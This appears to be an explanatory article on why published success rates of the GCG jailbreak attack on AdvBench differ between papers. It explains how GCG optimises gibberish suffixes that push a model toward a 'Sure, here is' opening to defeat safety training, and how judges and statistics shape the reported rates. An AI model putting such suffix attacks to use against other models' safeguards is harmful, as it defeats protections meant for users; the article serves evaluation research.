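# Why reported success rates of GCG attacks on AdvBench differ between papers, and how to read them

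## What GCG does, what AdvBench contains and what a success rate counts

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an automated search for text that makes a language model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. This text, called the *suffix*, is usually gibberish and goes at the end of the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published the method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, together with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests to test it on. Researchers with a new attack or defence have since run GCG as a baseline for comparison. They report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack works. Rates for the same model can differ widely. For Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 88%, while Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reported 32.5% using their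 own set of requests and their own way of judging replies.

### Refusals and the target string

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Llama 2). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. A program picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A model trained only to continue text may well continue a harmful request with a harmful answer, so developers give their chat models further training, called safety training, to decline such requests. Mazeika and colleagues write that this often leaves a model with a "refusal mechanism", by which it identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. The user then gets a refusal message, typically an apology and a statement that a language model cannot help with that.

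Before a request reaches the model, chat software wraps it in a template that marks whose turn it is and often includes a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. GCG leaves the template and the request unchanged and only adds tokens after the request, inside the user's turn.

Zou and colleagues chose the suffix tokens to make the model open its reply with "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. This opening is the *target string*. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because many different answers would satisfy a request, and an answer to one request doesn't help find a suffix that works on others. They also considered targeting only the first token, but a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" likely too. They hoped that a model that began by agreeing would go on to answer. The search works only on the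 opening, so someone has to check afterwards whether a harmful answer follows.

The search needs a number to push down. Write $x$ for the whole input, suffix included, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target string. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces exactly those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

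A loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to open with the target string, and a loss of 2 means it does so with a probability of about 0.14.

GCG lowers the loss efficiently by using the loss's gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the network, which requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attack therefore runs on open models such as Llama 2 and not directly on a model behind a company's interface. An attacker can still find a suffix on open models and then try it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues describe this procedure, called transfer, on the project's web page. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) follow the usual terminology, in which a white-box attacker knows every part of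 the system and a gray-box attacker lacks key parts, such as the weights.

### One step of the search

The obvious approach would be to try every possible replacement of one token. With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 640,000 runs of the model for a single change. GCG cuts this down in four moves:

1. For each position in the suffix, the gradient gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if some other token stood there. The search shortlists the *k* tokens with the most promising estimates at each position.
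2. It makes *B* candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: a position picked at random, and a replacement picked at random from that position's shortlist.
3. It runs the model on all *B* candidates and computes the exact loss of each.
4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The third move is needed because the gradient gives only a linear approximation of the loss, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping a whole token. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also shortlists by gradient and checks exactly, but it first chooses one position and tries all its candidates there. Zou and colleagues found that spreading the same number of candidates over all positions worked much better.

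A toy example with invented numbers shows one step. The suffix has three tokens, A B C, and a loss of 2.00. Let *k* = 2, so the shortlists hold six swaps in all, and let *B* = 3.

| Swap | Loss by the gradient's estimate | In the random draw? | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: A → D | 1.40 | no | 1.10 (never computed) |
| Position 1: A → E | 1.60 | yes | 1.90 |
| Position 2: B → F | 1.50 | yes | 2.30 |
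| Position 2: B → G | 1.80 | no | 1.75 (never computed) |
| Position 3: C → H | 1.70 | yes | 1.55 |
| Position 3: C → J | 1.90 | no | 2.05 (never computed) |

The search moves to A B H, with a loss of 1.55. Of the three swaps drawn, B → F had the best estimate but actually raised the loss. The exact check catches such errors. The best possible swap, A → D, was not drawn and so was never checked. If it had been drawn, the search would have moved to D B C, computed new gradients there and followed a different path.

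The fourth move in the published algorithm compares the candidates only with one another, not with the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. In the toy example, if the draw had produced B → F twice and C → J once, the search would have accepted C → J and the loss would have risen from 2.00 to 2.05. The algorithm returns the suffix it holds after the last step, which may not be the best one it found.

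Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, *k* = 256, *B* = 512 and 500 steps. The shortlists then hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them, so the best swap has slightly less than a one in ten chance of being tested. The random draw of swaps to test is the only place where chance enters the published search, and a number called the seed fixes it. Two runs with the same request, model and settings but different seeds can end with different suffixes, one that works and one that fails. For their transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues ran the same search under two seeds to get two suffixes.

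The search takes a lot of computation. One run needs 500 × 512 = 256,000 exact loss checks, plus a gradient at each step. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model evaluations for an attack on two models at once, which matches 513 per step for each model. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per suffix for a model of 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 100 requests take around 33 hours and the whole of AdvBench about a week. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, say they used only the first 100 requests in most experiments because of the computation required.

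### A suffix for each request, or one for all

In the *individual* setting, GCG runs a new search for each request and produces a suffix for that request alone. Zou and colleagues did this for the first 100 requests, so their individual rate is the share of 100 separate searches that succeeded.

In the *universal* setting, GCG searches for a single suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 requests, then measured its success rate on those 25 (the train rate) and on 100 others that the search had not used (the held-out or test rate). Each request has its own target string and its own loss. To make its shortlists, the search limits the size of each request's gradient so that no one request dominates, then adds the gradients up. It chooses among the candidates by adding up their losses across the requests.

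The search starts with the first of the 25 requests and adds the next one whenever the current suffix succeeds on every request in use, carrying on from the same suffix. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all 25. However, a run can get stuck. If the suffix never succeeds on the first seven requests together, the search reaches its last step without having used the other eighteen. The search also needs its own test of success to decide when to add a request, and this test may be cruder than the one that produces the final rate.

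Many papers write only "GCG" for both the individual and the universal setting. Mazeika and colleagues call the first GCG and the second GCG-Multi, and use GCG-Transfer for suffixes optimised on several models together. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 56% in the individual setting and a train rate of 88% in the universal setting.

### What is in AdvBench

AdvBench has two parts. One, "harmful strings", contains 500 pieces of offensive or dangerous text, each 3 to 44 tokens long. The optimised tokens make up the entire prompt, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly, so scoring needs no judgment.

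The "harmful behaviors" are instructions, and most later papers mean this part when they write "AdvBench". Zou and colleagues wrote 50 of them by hand, then repeatedly gave a language model without safety training five of these at random and had it write ten more. Their paper gives the total as 500, but the released file has 520, as *SEMA* (2026) points out. Each instruction comes with a target string. When the instruction asks the model to produce some item, the target is "Sure, here's" followed by the name of the item.

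AdvBench's requests are repetitive because a model wrote them, ten variations at a time, from five examples. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of requests and found that over 45% of requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the problems in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mazeika and colleagues merged requests by meaning, partly by hand, and counted 58 distinct behaviors in the whole set.

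Golchin and Wetter conclude that the repetition in AdvBench makes models look safer than they are, but this is true only if models refuse the repeated requests more readily than the rest. Either way, the repeated themes count for more in the average, and 100 AdvBench requests provide less information than 100 unrelated ones would.

### What counts as a success

Zou and colleagues counted a test on one of the behaviors as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior". The instructions did not have to be correct, since models differ in their ability to provide correct ones. They added that telling an attempt from an evasion may take human judgment.

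Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so two kinds of automatic judge now do most of the scoring. A *keyword judge* looks for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and counts the reply as a success if it finds none. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) attributes this rule to Zou and colleagues, and Mazeika and colleagues list AdvBench as scored by matching substrings. Versions of the rule differ in detail. For example, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and also requires a reply of at least ten characters. The rule is free, instant and perfectly repeatable, but it checks only for refusal phrases, not for whether the reply attempts the behavior. It therefore counts rambling nonsense as a success and a reply that apologises and then complies in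 full as a failure.

A *model judge* is a language model that reads the reply, usually along with the request, and decides whether the reply fulfils the request. In one common setup, GPT-4 scores the reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B to judge replies by written criteria. The attempt must be clear and more than minimal. Code with errors still counts, but talking about the behavior without carrying it out does not.

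Keyword matching and model judges can give very different success rates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks that put the request in a little-used language and got a mean ASR of 96.0% with keywords and 2.7% with a model judge. This gap is extreme and probably a special case, because a list of English phrases will miss a refusal in another language. For GCG itself, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that rules that check how a reply begins gave consistently higher rates than GPT-4o as judge.

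### The rate as a fraction

With $N$ requests $q_1, \dots, q_N$, a reply $r_i$ to each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(r_i, q_i)$$

This assumes one reply per request. If the attacker gets *k* attempts (a different *k* from the shortlist size), the result is ASR@k, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that both measures count goals met, not attacks that worked, so extra attempts raise the rate even when the attack is no better. They calculate that a request that yields a harmful reply 1% of the time will yield at least one in 392 attempts with probability 0.98.

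Everything else is hidden inside $q_i$, $r_i$ and $J$. The table sets out the choices, with the original individual experiment as the example.

| Choice | What it settles | Zou and colleagues, individual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | which ones, and how many | first 100 behaviors |
| Model and prompt format | exact model, chat template, system prompt | Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat, default template |
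| Search | setting, suffix length, *k*, *B*, seed | one suffix per request; 20 tokens, *k* = 256, *B* = 512 |
| Stopping | step limit, any earlier exit, which suffix to keep | 500 steps |
| Reply generation | how the program picks tokens, length, number of replies | most probable token each time, according to Mazeika and colleagues |
| Judge | keywords, model or human, and the criterion | "a reasonable attempt", with human judgment where needed |

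Mazeika and colleagues varied only the length of the replies and found that success rates measured by substring matching changed by up to 30%. When the model always picks the most probable token, a longer reply is the shorter one with more text added. The extra text may add a refusal phrase but can't remove one, so the success rate under substring matching can only fall or stay the same as replies get longer. A paper that cuts replies off early can therefore report a higher success rate than one that allows longer replies, even with the same suffixes and model.

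## Tracing the quoted Llama-2 figures to what each one measured

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran GCG as a baseline on three newer models. On two of them, it succeeded about as often as the plain request with no attack. To show that such a low result was plausible, they listed five success rates from earlier papers for GCG on AdvBench against Llama-2-7B-Chat: 88% from Zou and colleagues; 68% from *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024); 43% from *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023); 33% from a different paper with the same short title, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023); and 23.7% from *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024). They thought the spread was "likely due to its stochastic nature", meaning the random draws in GCG's search.

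Random draws do affect every GCG result. But the five papers also counted successes over different requests, in different settings and with different judges.

| Quoted rate | Source | What it is the rate of | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Zou and colleagues | one suffix, on the 25 requests used to optimise it | "a reasonable attempt" |
| 68% | Guo and colleagues | a separate suffix for each of 50 selected requests | GPT-4 |
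| 43% | Liu and colleagues | a separate suffix for each of 520 requests | a GPT model |
| 33% | Zhu and colleagues | three runs, one a complete success and two complete failures | GPT-4 |
| 23.7% | Paulus and colleagues | a separate suffix for each request in a training split | keywords |

Two papers call their method AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues start with human-written jailbreak prompts and improve them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best candidates. Zhu and colleagues use gradients to build a readable suffix from scratch, one token at a time. Both ran GCG on Llama-2 for comparison, so "the GCG baseline in AutoDAN" could mean either 43% or 33%.

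### Three Llama-2 rates in the original paper

Zou and colleagues reported three GCG rates on the harmful behaviors for each model, next to the rates for the earlier method AutoPrompt.

| Setting | Requests scored | Llama-2: GCG | Llama-2: AutoPrompt | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 100 | 56% | 45% | 99% | 95% |
| Universal, train | 25 | 88% | 36% | 100% | 96% |
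| Universal, held-out | 100 | 84% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

The 88% means that one suffix worked on 22 of 25 requests, so each request changes the rate by four percentage points. The same suffix worked on 84 of 100 unseen requests.

The paper's summary of results gives GCG's success rate on harmful behaviors as 100% for Vicuna and 88% for Llama-2, against 96% and 36% for prior work, without specifying that all four are train rates. The preceding sentence is about the harmful strings, which Zou and colleagues attacked one at a time, so a reader could easily assume that they attacked the behaviors one at a time too. In the introduction, however, the result for behaviors on Vicuna, 99 out of 100, is an individual rate. The number 88 also appears there twice, but as the percentage of harmful strings that GCG made Vicuna output exactly.

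GCG's lead over AutoPrompt also depends on the setting. On Llama-2, it is 52 points by the train rate and 11 by the individual rate.

The figures quoted from Guo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Paulus and colleagues are all individual rates, as is the 32.5% that Mazeika and colleagues reported on their own requests. The comparable figure for all four is therefore 56%, not 88%.

GCG oddly did better on Llama-2 with one suffix for all requests (84%) than with a suffix made for each (56%). Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw the same pattern on newer models and suggested that a search on a single request "overfits" to it. Overfitting normally hurts results on new requests, not on the one being fitted, so their explanation works only if the suffix fits the target string very closely and the model then fails to go on to an answer. The difference could also be luck, because the 84% depends on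 one search that went well, while the 56% averages over 100 searches. AutoPrompt shows the opposite pattern on Llama-2, with a higher rate in the individual setting, so no general rule converts one kind of rate into the other.

### Two scores for the same replies

Guo and colleagues scored GCG's results on Llama-2 in two ways. GCG succeeded on 45 of 50 requests (90%) when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, and on 34 (68%) when GPT-4 judged the replies. At least 11 replies therefore contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4 classified them as failures. Randomness in the search cannot explain this gap, because both methods scored the output of the same searches.

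Dotsinski and Eustratiadis quoted the lower of the two rates, the one based on GPT-4's judgments. This is reasonable, since Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments better than keyword matching did. But the 23.7% at the bottom of the list is a keyword rate. If the list had used keyword rates wherever a paper reported one, its second entry would have been 90%, higher than the original paper's figure.

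Liu and colleagues also used two judges. Their keyword rate was 45.4% (236 of 520 requests), and a GPT model asked whether each reply essentially answered the request gave a rate of 43.1% (224 requests). The two rates differ by about two points, compared with 22 points for Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues ended each search as soon as a reply contained no refusal phrase, which favoured replies that pass the keyword test. Because the gap varies between papers, someone who has only a keyword rate can't estimate the model-judged rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

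The two teams also used different requests: Liu and colleagues used all 520, while Guo and colleagues picked 50 that covered a wide range of topics with few duplicates. This difference probably matters less than it seems, though Guo and colleagues compared the two sets only for their own attack, not for GCG. On Llama-2, their attack's keyword rate was 92% on the 50 requests and 88.9% on all 520, and its GPT-4 rate was 66% on the 50 and 67.1% on all 520.

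### A mean of three runs

The 33% from Zhu and colleagues is reported in full as 33.3 ± 57.7, where 57.7 is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the separate runs lie from their mean. Because success rates must fall between 0 and 100%, a standard deviation this large around a mean of 33.3 is possible only if there were three runs, one at 100% and two at 0%.

Suppose there are $n$ runs with success rates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each between 0 and 100, and a mean of $m$. The sample standard deviation $s$ is given by

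$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m)^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2 - n m^2\right)$$

No rate is above 100, so $x_i^2 \le 100\,x_i$, and the sum of the squares is at most $100\,n m$. Therefore

$$s \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\; m\,(100 - m)}$$

The two sides are equal only when every run scored exactly 0 or 100. For a mean of 33.3, the limits are as follows.

| Number of runs | Largest possible standard deviation |
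|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 54.4 |
| 5 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 49.7 |

A mean of 33.3 with a standard deviation of 57.7 requires three runs, with scores of 100, 0 and 0. Two runs with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 47.1, when one scores 66.7 and the other 0. Five or ten runs with that mean can't reach 57.7 either. Each value in the paper's main results table, which does not include Llama-2, is an average over five runs.

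These scores could come from three runs that each optimised a suffix for a single request, since such a run can only score 0% or 100%, with one run succeeding. They could also come from three universal suffixes, if one worked on every request and the other two on none. The default setup in Zhu and colleagues trained a universal suffix on 25 requests and tested it on the next 25. In either case, one more successful run would have made the quoted rate 67%, and one fewer would have made it 0%.

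This is the only entry in the list that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's explanation fits well. The number provides almost no evidence of how often GCG works on Llama-2, and listing it as "33%" next to a rate based on 520 searches makes it look far more precise than it is.

### The lowest rate and the universal rates beside it

Paulus and colleagues trained a language model to write attack suffixes, so they split AdvBench into training and test requests. The 23.7% is GCG's success rate on the training requests, with a separate search for each request and success judged by keywords. The "training" label means little for GCG here, because each search is scored on the request it was run for. The 23.7% is therefore the same kind of rate as the 56% from Zou and colleagues and the 45.4% from Liu and colleagues.

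Paulus and colleagues point out that GCG needs a single universal suffix to attack unseen requests. Their suffix succeeded on 0.3% of the training requests and 1.0% of the held-out ones, with one attempt per request. Zou and colleagues had reported 88% and 84% for the same two success rates.

The 0.3% also indicates roughly how many requests were tested. AdvBench has 520 behaviors, and if one suffix was scored on at most that many requests, a rate that rounds to 0.3% means it succeeded once in 286 to 400 requests. That is at least eleven times as many requests as the 25 that Zou and colleagues used. A suffix that has to work on hundreds of requests is harder to find, and a search that adds requests one by one may also have stalled near the beginning. Either would explain a rate near zero on both the training and held-out requests, whereas a suffix that had only overfitted would have a high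 rate on the training requests and a low rate on the held-out ones.

The individual rate is 23 points above the universal train rate in this paper, but 32 points below it in the original paper. In an overview of earlier attacks, Paulus and colleagues rate GCG's success rate as "high". That is a fair description of GCG in general, but someone who read only the overview would not expect the Llama-2 results.

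### System prompts and step counts

Meta first released Llama 2 with a default system prompt that told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid unsafe answers. According to Zhu and colleagues, official guidance from 4 August 2023 onwards was to leave the system prompt empty, and FastChat, a library many researchers use to format prompts, followed from version 0.2.24. Zou and colleagues had published in July and used the earlier default. They reported only that they kept the default conversation template, so a researcher who follows that description with a newer version of FastChat will send the model a different prompt.

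Guo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues attacked Llama-2 without a system prompt, which should have made their task easier. When Guo and colleagues put the old system prompt back, their own attack and both AutoDAN attacks did worse on Llama-2, as scored by GPT-4. They didn't report this comparison for GCG. So the system prompt might help explain why Guo and colleagues got a higher individual rate than Zou and colleagues, but it can't explain why Liu and colleagues got a lower one.

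Papers also disagree about how the original experiment generated its replies. Zhu and colleagues sampled replies at random, at a temperature of 1.0 (which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged), and described this as consistent with Zou and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that the original experiment always took the most probable token, so the two descriptions can't both be right about the same runs.

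The reported success rates don't rise with the step limit either. Zou and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues set a limit of 500 steps. Liu and colleagues used 1,000, which they called the official settings, and got half the keyword rate that Guo and colleagues did. The step limit is also a poor guide to how much computation a search did. For GCG on Llama-2, Guo and colleagues needed an average of 235 minutes per request on a V100 graphics processor, while Liu and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on an A100, a faster model. Mazeika and colleagues took about 20 minutes on an A100 for 500 steps. Many of the searches in Liu and colleagues may therefore have ended well before step 1,000, or tested fewer candidates at each step.

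### Comparing like with like

The next table sorts the rates by setting and then by judge. It omits the 33% rate, which could belong to either setting. The original paper's criterion for success is a reasonable attempt by the model to comply. But Guo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both describe that paper as matching refusal phrases, so the table puts its rates next to the keyword rates.

| Setting | Judge | Source | Requests scored | ASR |
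|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | keywords | Guo and colleagues | 50 selected | 90% |
| Individual | reasonable attempt | Zou and colleagues | first 100 | 56% |
| Individual | keywords | Liu and colleagues | all 520 | 45.4% |
| Individual | keywords | Paulus and colleagues | training split | 23.7% |
| Individual | GPT-4 | Guo and colleagues | 50 selected | 68% |
| Individual | GPT model | Liu and colleagues | all 520 | 43.1% |
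| Universal, train | reasonable attempt | Zou and colleagues | 25 | 88% |
| Universal, train | keywords | Paulus and colleagues | training split | 0.3% |
| Universal, held-out | reasonable attempt | Zou and colleagues | 100 | 84% |
| Universal, held-out | keywords | Paulus and colleagues | test split | 1.0% |

Sorting the rates by what they measured changes their ranking. The original paper ranks first in the quoted list, 20 points ahead of Guo and colleagues, but second among the individual keyword rates, 34 points behind them.

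The spread does not shrink when rates are compared within the same setting. The quoted rates span 64 points, from 23.7% to 88%, while the individual keyword rates span 66, from 23.7% to 90%, and the universal train rates are almost 88 points apart. Mixing up the settings misleads readers about who found what, but the teams also got very different results from nominally the same experiment.

### Other GCG rates for the same model

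The same papers contain other GCG results on Llama-2 that could be mistaken for the baseline. Liu and colleagues tested the suffix optimised for each request on the next 20 requests in the file, where it worked 12.9% of the time by keywords and 13.3% by the GPT model. This is a kind of held-out rate, but each suffix was optimised on only one request, so it is not comparable to the 84% from Zou and colleagues. They also tested suffixes optimised on other models against Llama-2. By keywords, those from Vicuna worked 2.7% of the time and those from Guanaco, another open chat model, worked 2.3% of the time.

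Guo and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama-2 in a harder task, where a second instruction after the attack text specified how the model should write its answer. The keyword rate was 62% when the instruction set an emotional tone, 64% when it required certain words, 44% when it required a format and 54% when it asked for the style of a social media post. So the keyword rates for GCG on Llama-2 range from 44% to 90% within this one paper.

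JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, reports a single-digit success rate for GCG on Llama-2. That is far below every individual rate in the table above, but JailbreakBench uses its own requests and its own judge, so the gap can't be attributed to the search alone.

### Where the remaining difference lies

The teams' results agree much more closely on Vicuna-7B. In the individual setting, GCG's success rate was 99% for Zou and colleagues, 100% for Guo and colleagues and 97.1% for Liu and colleagues, with the last two using keywords to judge success. All three evidently had a working version of GCG. Vicuna is so easy to attack that a weaker search succeeds almost as often as a stronger one, and differences between searches show up only on a model that is harder to attack. A high rate on Vicuna is therefore little assurance that a GCG baseline will be strong on Llama-2.

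Guo and colleagues also ran Liu and colleagues' attack on Llama-2. This allows a second comparison, because both papers have results for two attacks on that model.

| Attack on Llama-2 | Judge | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | keywords | 60% | 60.8% |
| Genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | GPT | 66% | 65.6% |
| GCG | keywords | 90% | 45.4% |
| GCG | GPT | 68% | 43.1% |

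The two papers' results for the genetic algorithm agree to within a point under either judge. Their GCG results differ by 45 points under the keyword judge and 25 under the GPT judge. If the 50 requests Guo and colleagues selected were easier, or their judges more lenient, their score for the genetic algorithm should also have been higher. With only 50 requests, some of the agreement may be luck. Still, the GCG gap most likely comes from differences in when each team stopped the search, which suffix it kept, and what its code did at each step.

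## Estimating how much of the spread is chance

Chance alone could move these rates, so we need to estimate by how much before attributing the remaining gap to differences in code. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggested that GCG's random draws were the likely reason for the whole spread, and they treated gaps of a few percentage points in their own universal results as possible variation between runs. Chance can affect a success rate in three ways: a team may happen to test easy or hard requests, the search's random choices may lead to a stronger or weaker suffix, and, if the model picks its words at random, a suffix that works once may fail the next time.

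### Luck in which requests a team tests

Suppose a team draws $N$ requests at random from a large pool and GCG succeeds on $s$ of them. The observed rate, $\hat p = s/N$, will differ somewhat from the rate in the whole pool. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the pool's rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval suits success rates because it stays between 0 and 100% and works reasonably well on small samples:

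$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 22 successes in 25, this comes to (0.957 ± 0.149) / 1.154, or 70% to 96%. The next table gives the intervals for the Llama-2 rates.

| Source and judge | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, universal train | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70–96% |
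| Guo and colleagues, keywords | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-4 | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54–79% |
| Zou and colleagues, individual | 56 of 100 | 56% | 46–65% |
| Liu and colleagues, keywords | 236 of 520 | 45.4% | 41–50% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT model | 224 of 520 | 43.1% | 39–47% |
| Zhu and colleagues, three runs | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6–79% |
| Paulus and colleagues, keywords | about 71 of 300 | 23.7% | 19–29% |

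The last row assumes 300 training requests, which fits the range worked out earlier from the 0.3% universal rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, where 75 successes in 150 leave a range of 41.7% to 58.3%. They list papers that tested only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and complain that few authors report any uncertainty.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is too large to be luck, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the higher rate $p_1$ has a Wilson interval from $l_1$ to $u_1$, and the lower rate $p_2$ one from $l_2$ to $u_2$, the difference $d = p_1 - p_2$ has a 95% interval from

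$$d - \sqrt{(p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad d + \sqrt{(u_1 - p_1)^2 + (p_2 - l_2)^2}$$

| Rates compared | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zou universal train (88%) and Guo GPT-4 (68%) | 20 | −1 to 36 |
| Zou individual (56%) and Liu keywords (45.4%) | 11 | 0 to 21 |
| Guo GPT-4 (68%) and Liu GPT model (43.1%) | 25 | 10 to 37 |
| Liu keywords (45.4%) and Paulus keywords (23.7%) | 22 | 15 to 28 |
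| Guo keywords (90%) and Zou individual (56%) | 34 | 19 to 45 |
| Guo keywords (90%) and Liu keywords (45.4%) | 45 | 32 to 52 |

Chance in the choice of requests could account for the 20 points between the two highest figures in the quoted list, though those two figures measure different things. It could barely account for the difference between Zou and colleagues' individual rate and Liu and colleagues' rate, and it can't account for the other four gaps. Even if chance explains as much as the interval allows, 32 of the 45 points between Guo and colleagues' rate and Liu and colleagues' rate need another explanation.

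*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports an even lower success rate for GCG on Llama-2, with human labellers counting 4.2% of replies as successes. The paper scored 1,040 replies from two models. If each model gave half of them, the rate is 22 of 520, with an interval of 3% to 6%. Chance differences in which requests were sampled can't plausibly explain the gap between this rate and 43%.

These intervals assume that the requests were drawn at random and are unrelated to one another. Zou and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues didn't draw theirs at random, and the near-duplicates in AdvBench make the intervals too narrow. If requests come in groups of $m$ near-copies, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ requests carry only as much information as $N / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ unrelated ones. Mazeika and colleagues counted 58 distinct behaviors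 in the set, which makes $m$ about nine. Nobody has published $\rho$ for GCG. If it is 0.3, which is a guess, the 520 requests carry as much information as about 153 unrelated ones, and the interval around 43.1% widens from 39–47% to 35–51%. The interval for the gap between the 90% and the 45.4% hardly changes, with its lower limit dropping from 32 points to 31.

### Search luck when each request has its own search

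In the individual setting, randomness in GCG's search can change the success rate only a little, because the rate averages over searches on many requests, and lucky and unlucky searches tend to cancel out.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a fresh search on request $i$ succeeds, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances. If a team reruns the whole experiment on the same $N$ requests with new seeds, the variance of its success rate is

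$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}$$

The two sides are equal when every request is equally hard. If GCG always breaks some requests and never breaks the others, the left side is zero and the seed doesn't affect the rate. The standard deviation between reruns is therefore at most 5 points for a rate near 56% on 100 requests, and at most 2.2 points for a rate near 45% on 520 requests. The gap between Guo and colleagues' 90% and Liu and colleagues' 45.4% is more than nine times the largest standard deviation that random seeds could produce in that difference, so GCG's "stochastic nature" can't be the reason for it.

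The Wilson intervals in the table already include this kind of luck, because each success or failure depends on both the request and the search that ran on it. This assumes that the searches are lucky or unlucky independently of one another. A wrong chat template or a bug in the code would spoil all of them at once, but that is an error rather than chance.

How far seeds matter below the upper limit depends on how consistently the attack breaks the same requests. The usual measure of this is φ (phi), the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no outcomes. If both runs succeed on $a$ requests, only the first run on $b$, only the second on $c$, and neither on $d$, then

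$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A φ of 1 means that the two runs broke exactly the same requests, and 0 means that their successes overlapped no more than those of two unrelated runs with the same success rates would. For example, if two runs each break 74 of 100 requests, and 67 of those are the same, then $a = 67$, $b = c = 7$ and $d = 19$, so φ is 0.64.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured φ between repeated runs of an attack on an undefended Vicuna-7B. Three runs with different seeds gave pairwise values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.62. The attack was a genetic search in the style of Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, not GCG. It recombined sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and ran on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the judge's repeated gradings of identical replies. These agreed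 at 0.93 on average, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search rather than the judge.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same attack succeeded on about 15% of requests and was much less consistent. The three pairs of runs gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, averaging 0.30. The 0.504 came from the first two seeds and was the only estimate until a third seed was run. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that a value from one pair of runs is unreliable.

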